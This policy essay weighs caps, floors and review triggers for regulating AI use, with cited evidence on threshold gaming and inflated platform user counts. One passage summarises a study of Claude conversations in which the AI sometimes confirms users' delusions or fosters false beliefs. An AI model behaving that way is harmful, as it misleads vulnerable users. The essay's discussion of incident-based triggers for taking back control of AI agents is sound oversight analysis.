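AI researchers disagree about whether fixed limits are a good idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. One participant, who works on forecasting, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can reach it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to what people fear, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

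Another participant worried that a red line set too early would hold back useful work and that one set too late would be useless. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a fair defence of a crude rule that everybody can check. Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers hold each view.

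### What a wrong number costs

If the right number is unknown, it makes sense to choose the kind of rule that does least damage when the number is wrong.

| Rule | If the number is too strict | If the number is too lax |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | People go without useful AI until the law changes | Harm occurs while everybody complies |
| Floor | Organisations pay for staff or skills they don't need | Organisations cut back to the floor and find it isn't enough |
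| Review trigger | A legislature holds an unnecessary review | The review comes after the damage |

Suppose a cap that is too strict costs the public €5 million a month in lost benefits, and the legislature takes two years to correct it. That mistake costs €120 million, whereas an unnecessary review might cost €2 million. If a timely review could prevent a loss of €200 million, it is worth holding whenever it has more than a 1% chance of doing so. A legislature can therefore set a review trigger well below the level at which it would risk setting a cap.

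It can also choose the level before it has good data. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks. Choosing early also has a political advantage, since companies lobby harder over a number once they know whether they are above or below it.

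For losses that are hard to reverse, the trigger has to allow for the time a response takes:

trigger level = minimum needed + yearly loss × years needed to respond

In the example of the colonoscopy doctors, the region needs 60 who can work without AI and loses five a year. If a review takes one year and training new doctors takes five, the trigger should be at 60 + 5 × 6 = 90 doctors. With only a floor of 60, the region would learn of the problem too late to keep the service safe.

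A review can also end without a decision, as Odum's remarks on red tape suggest. The law could set a default for that case, such as barring any increase in the share of AI decisions until the legislature votes. Companies that profit from adoption would then want a quick vote, but their opponents would have a reason to stall, so the pause should probably expire after a fixed time. If reviews are frequent, for instance after every two-point rise in the share, the legislature may start approving increases with as little scrutiny as a caseworker who only clicks.

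### Stopping at 49 employees

A threshold that brings new costs gives organisations a reason to stop just below it. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) shows that firms cluster just below that size and that their number drops sharply at the threshold. It estimates that the laws burden firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

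Some of those firms may be larger than they report. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different official records, found a much weaker pile-up in the payroll data, and concluded that many firms under-report their staff. A firm that really stops hiring gives up output and jobs, while a firm that under-reports escapes the rule and makes the statistics less accurate.

A similar gap would probably appear with AI. Suppose each automated decision saves a company €2, and any company that makes a million or more a year has to pay €300,000 for outside audits. A company that would otherwise make 1.1 million saves only €200,000 on the last 100,000, so it stops at 999,999. Crossing the threshold is profitable only for companies that want to make more than 1.15 million. A regulator who sees many reports of 990,000 or more and hardly any between 1 million and 1.15 million has good evidence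 that companies are avoiding the threshold, but can't tell from this whether they are using less AI or miscounting. If the audit costs grew gradually with each decision above a million, few companies would have a reason to stop there.

### The Dutch audience of YouTube

The Digital Services Act, the EU law behind the content moderation database, places its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms count their own users. They should count a person who uses both the app and the website only once and should leave out bots, but the law doesn't require them to track individuals.

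For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. That is more than the threshold for the whole EU. Even after Trujillo and colleagues allowed for every Dutch business (8.5 million) and the average number of foreign tourists in a month (2 million), YouTube's figure was 65% too high. Google, which owns YouTube, complains that the Commission has not given precise instructions, and says that privacy protections limit how well it can recognise one person on several devices. But the figures refer to users who were signed in, and Google writes in its report that the number should not generally exceed residents plus businesses.

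The error doesn't affect YouTube's status, because YouTube has far more than 45 million users. A platform close to that threshold would have an incentive to look for duplicates. If it first counted 46 million users, it would need to find only 3% duplicates to report 44.6 million, and with rules this loose it could probably defend the correction. Careless errors can raise or lower a count, but near a threshold they are likely to favor the company.

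### What a single measure leaves out

Even an accurate figure can cause harm when too much depends on it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

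This problem differs from Goodhart's law in that the measured figure can remain accurate. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day. She reads 60 files for five minutes each and spends the last hour finding out why the software keeps making a certain mistake. A new rule requires 72 files a day. She meets it by reading 72 files for five minutes each, which leaves no time to trace the mistake. The agency's reported figure improves, but the software keeps making the same mistake in thousands of files that nobody reviews.

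Holmström and Milgrom's argument is a reason to attach mild consequences to any measure that covers only part of the work. It is therefore another reason to prefer a review trigger to a cap with heavy fines. An organisation loses less by crossing the trigger, so it has less reason to neglect the work that isn't measured.

Regulators can also pair one measure with another that gets worse if people chase the first. Andrew Grove of Intel recommended this for factories in *High Output Management* (1983). For example, a manager who watches stock levels should also watch for shortages. Regulators could pair the number of files per reviewer with the share of planted errors that reviewers find. This would help identify reviewers who click through files without checking them, but detecting neglected investigations would require a third measure, such as the number of errors that recur.

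Random audits deter false reports if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

The benefits agency that clicked through 2,000 files saved about 164 hours a month, worth €6,560 at €40 an hour. If auditors visit one agency in 50 each month and always detect the clicking, the penalty has to be more than €328,000 to outweigh the saving. If they detect it half the time, it has to be twice that. Auditors can also choose at random which aspect of the work they examine, so that an agency can't safely neglect any of them. Comprehension audits also rely on surprise.

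Independent counts work best when the counter has nothing to gain and collects the data anyway, as a grid operator or a payroll company does. The counts needn't be exact. Trujillo and colleagues used only public statistics, without access to YouTube's records, to show that the Dutch figure was impossible.

### Measuring the harm itself

A regulator could also check a proxy by measuring the harm it is supposed to represent. The AI Futures Project's limit on catastrophic risk has to rely on expert estimates, but smaller harms leave evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

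The researchers studied whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three. Severe cases include Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. To protect privacy, the researchers saw summaries of similar conversations instead of the users' own text.

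Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. Because these rates measure only potential, the researchers also looked for signs that users had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

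The results suggest that a cap on total use would mostly restrict conversations with little potential for harm. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but less than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Suppose that among a million conversations, 400,000 are about software and 0.5% of them are potentially harmful in this sense, while 50,000 are about relationships and 8% are. Halving the software conversations would cut total use by 20% and potentially harmful conversations from 6,000 to 5,000. Halving the relationship conversations would cut total use by only 2.5% but potentially harmful conversations from 6,000 to 4,000.

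The rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but that isn't precise enough for something so rare. If the true rate were 0.076% and the model wrongly rated just 0.1% of harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would outnumber real cases. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude, and they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently. The study also doesn't count lost skills as harm unless people need them to judge or act for themselves, so it provides little evidence about irreversibility and none about jobs.

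User satisfaction would be a poor substitute. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed, users grew more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. A rise like this would justify a review to look for the cause, but it would be a weak basis for an automatic limit.

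### A trigger that follows incidents

If harm is at least partly visible, a rule can respond to it without anybody deciding in advance what share of AI decisions is too high. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, propose such a rule for a single AI agent. They assume that errors come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands something builds its next steps on the mistake:

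expected incidents per day = baseline + what remains of the effect of each earlier incident

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 incidents a day, and each incident raises the expected rate by 0.05, an effect that halves every week. Just after the third of three incidents a week apart, the expected rate is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125, or about 0.19. If the limit is 0.18, a person takes over because the rate is above it. After one quiet week the rate falls to about 0.14, and the agent could resume if the limit for resuming is 0.15. Setting this limit below the first avoids constant handovers, which take time.

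There is some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues tested their model on 78 AI coding-agent sessions containing 52 errors, and on a benchmark with about 9,000 decisions. In both tests, information about earlier incidents improved the predictions. They call these tests exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional. A difficult task could produce several errors without one causing the next, but a trigger requires only that one error predicts another. The rule for handing over control has been shown to work only in simulations, where it did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. It also assumes that supervisors notice incidents promptly.

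A regulator could apply the same idea to a whole sector, for instance by holding a review when the number of wrongly refused benefit claims rises sharply. If two countries both let AI make 80% of these decisions, only the one with a growing number of serious errors would have to review the practice. California has a similar power to restrict a robotaxi fleet when safety requires it.

The trigger needs enough incidents to distinguish a trend from chance. If a sector normally has four serious incidents a quarter and they occur independently, it will have eight or more in about 5% of quarters by chance, or about one false alarm every five years. With 40 a quarter, a doubling by chance is practically impossible. If incidents cluster, false alarms are more frequent. The regulator should track the number of incidents as well as the rate per decision. If AI use and incidents both double, each decision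 is as safe as before, but twice as many people are harmed, and no single agency has a reason to notice.

Companies could keep the count low by not looking for incidents, and a company that improves its detection would appear to get worse. The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to be much harsher than the consequences of reporting one, and some of the reports should come from people the company doesn't control, such as patients or claimants who appeal.

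Incidents are a poor guide to harms that build up unnoticed, such as the loss of doctors who can work without AI, so the region with the colonoscopy doctors would still need its review at 90.
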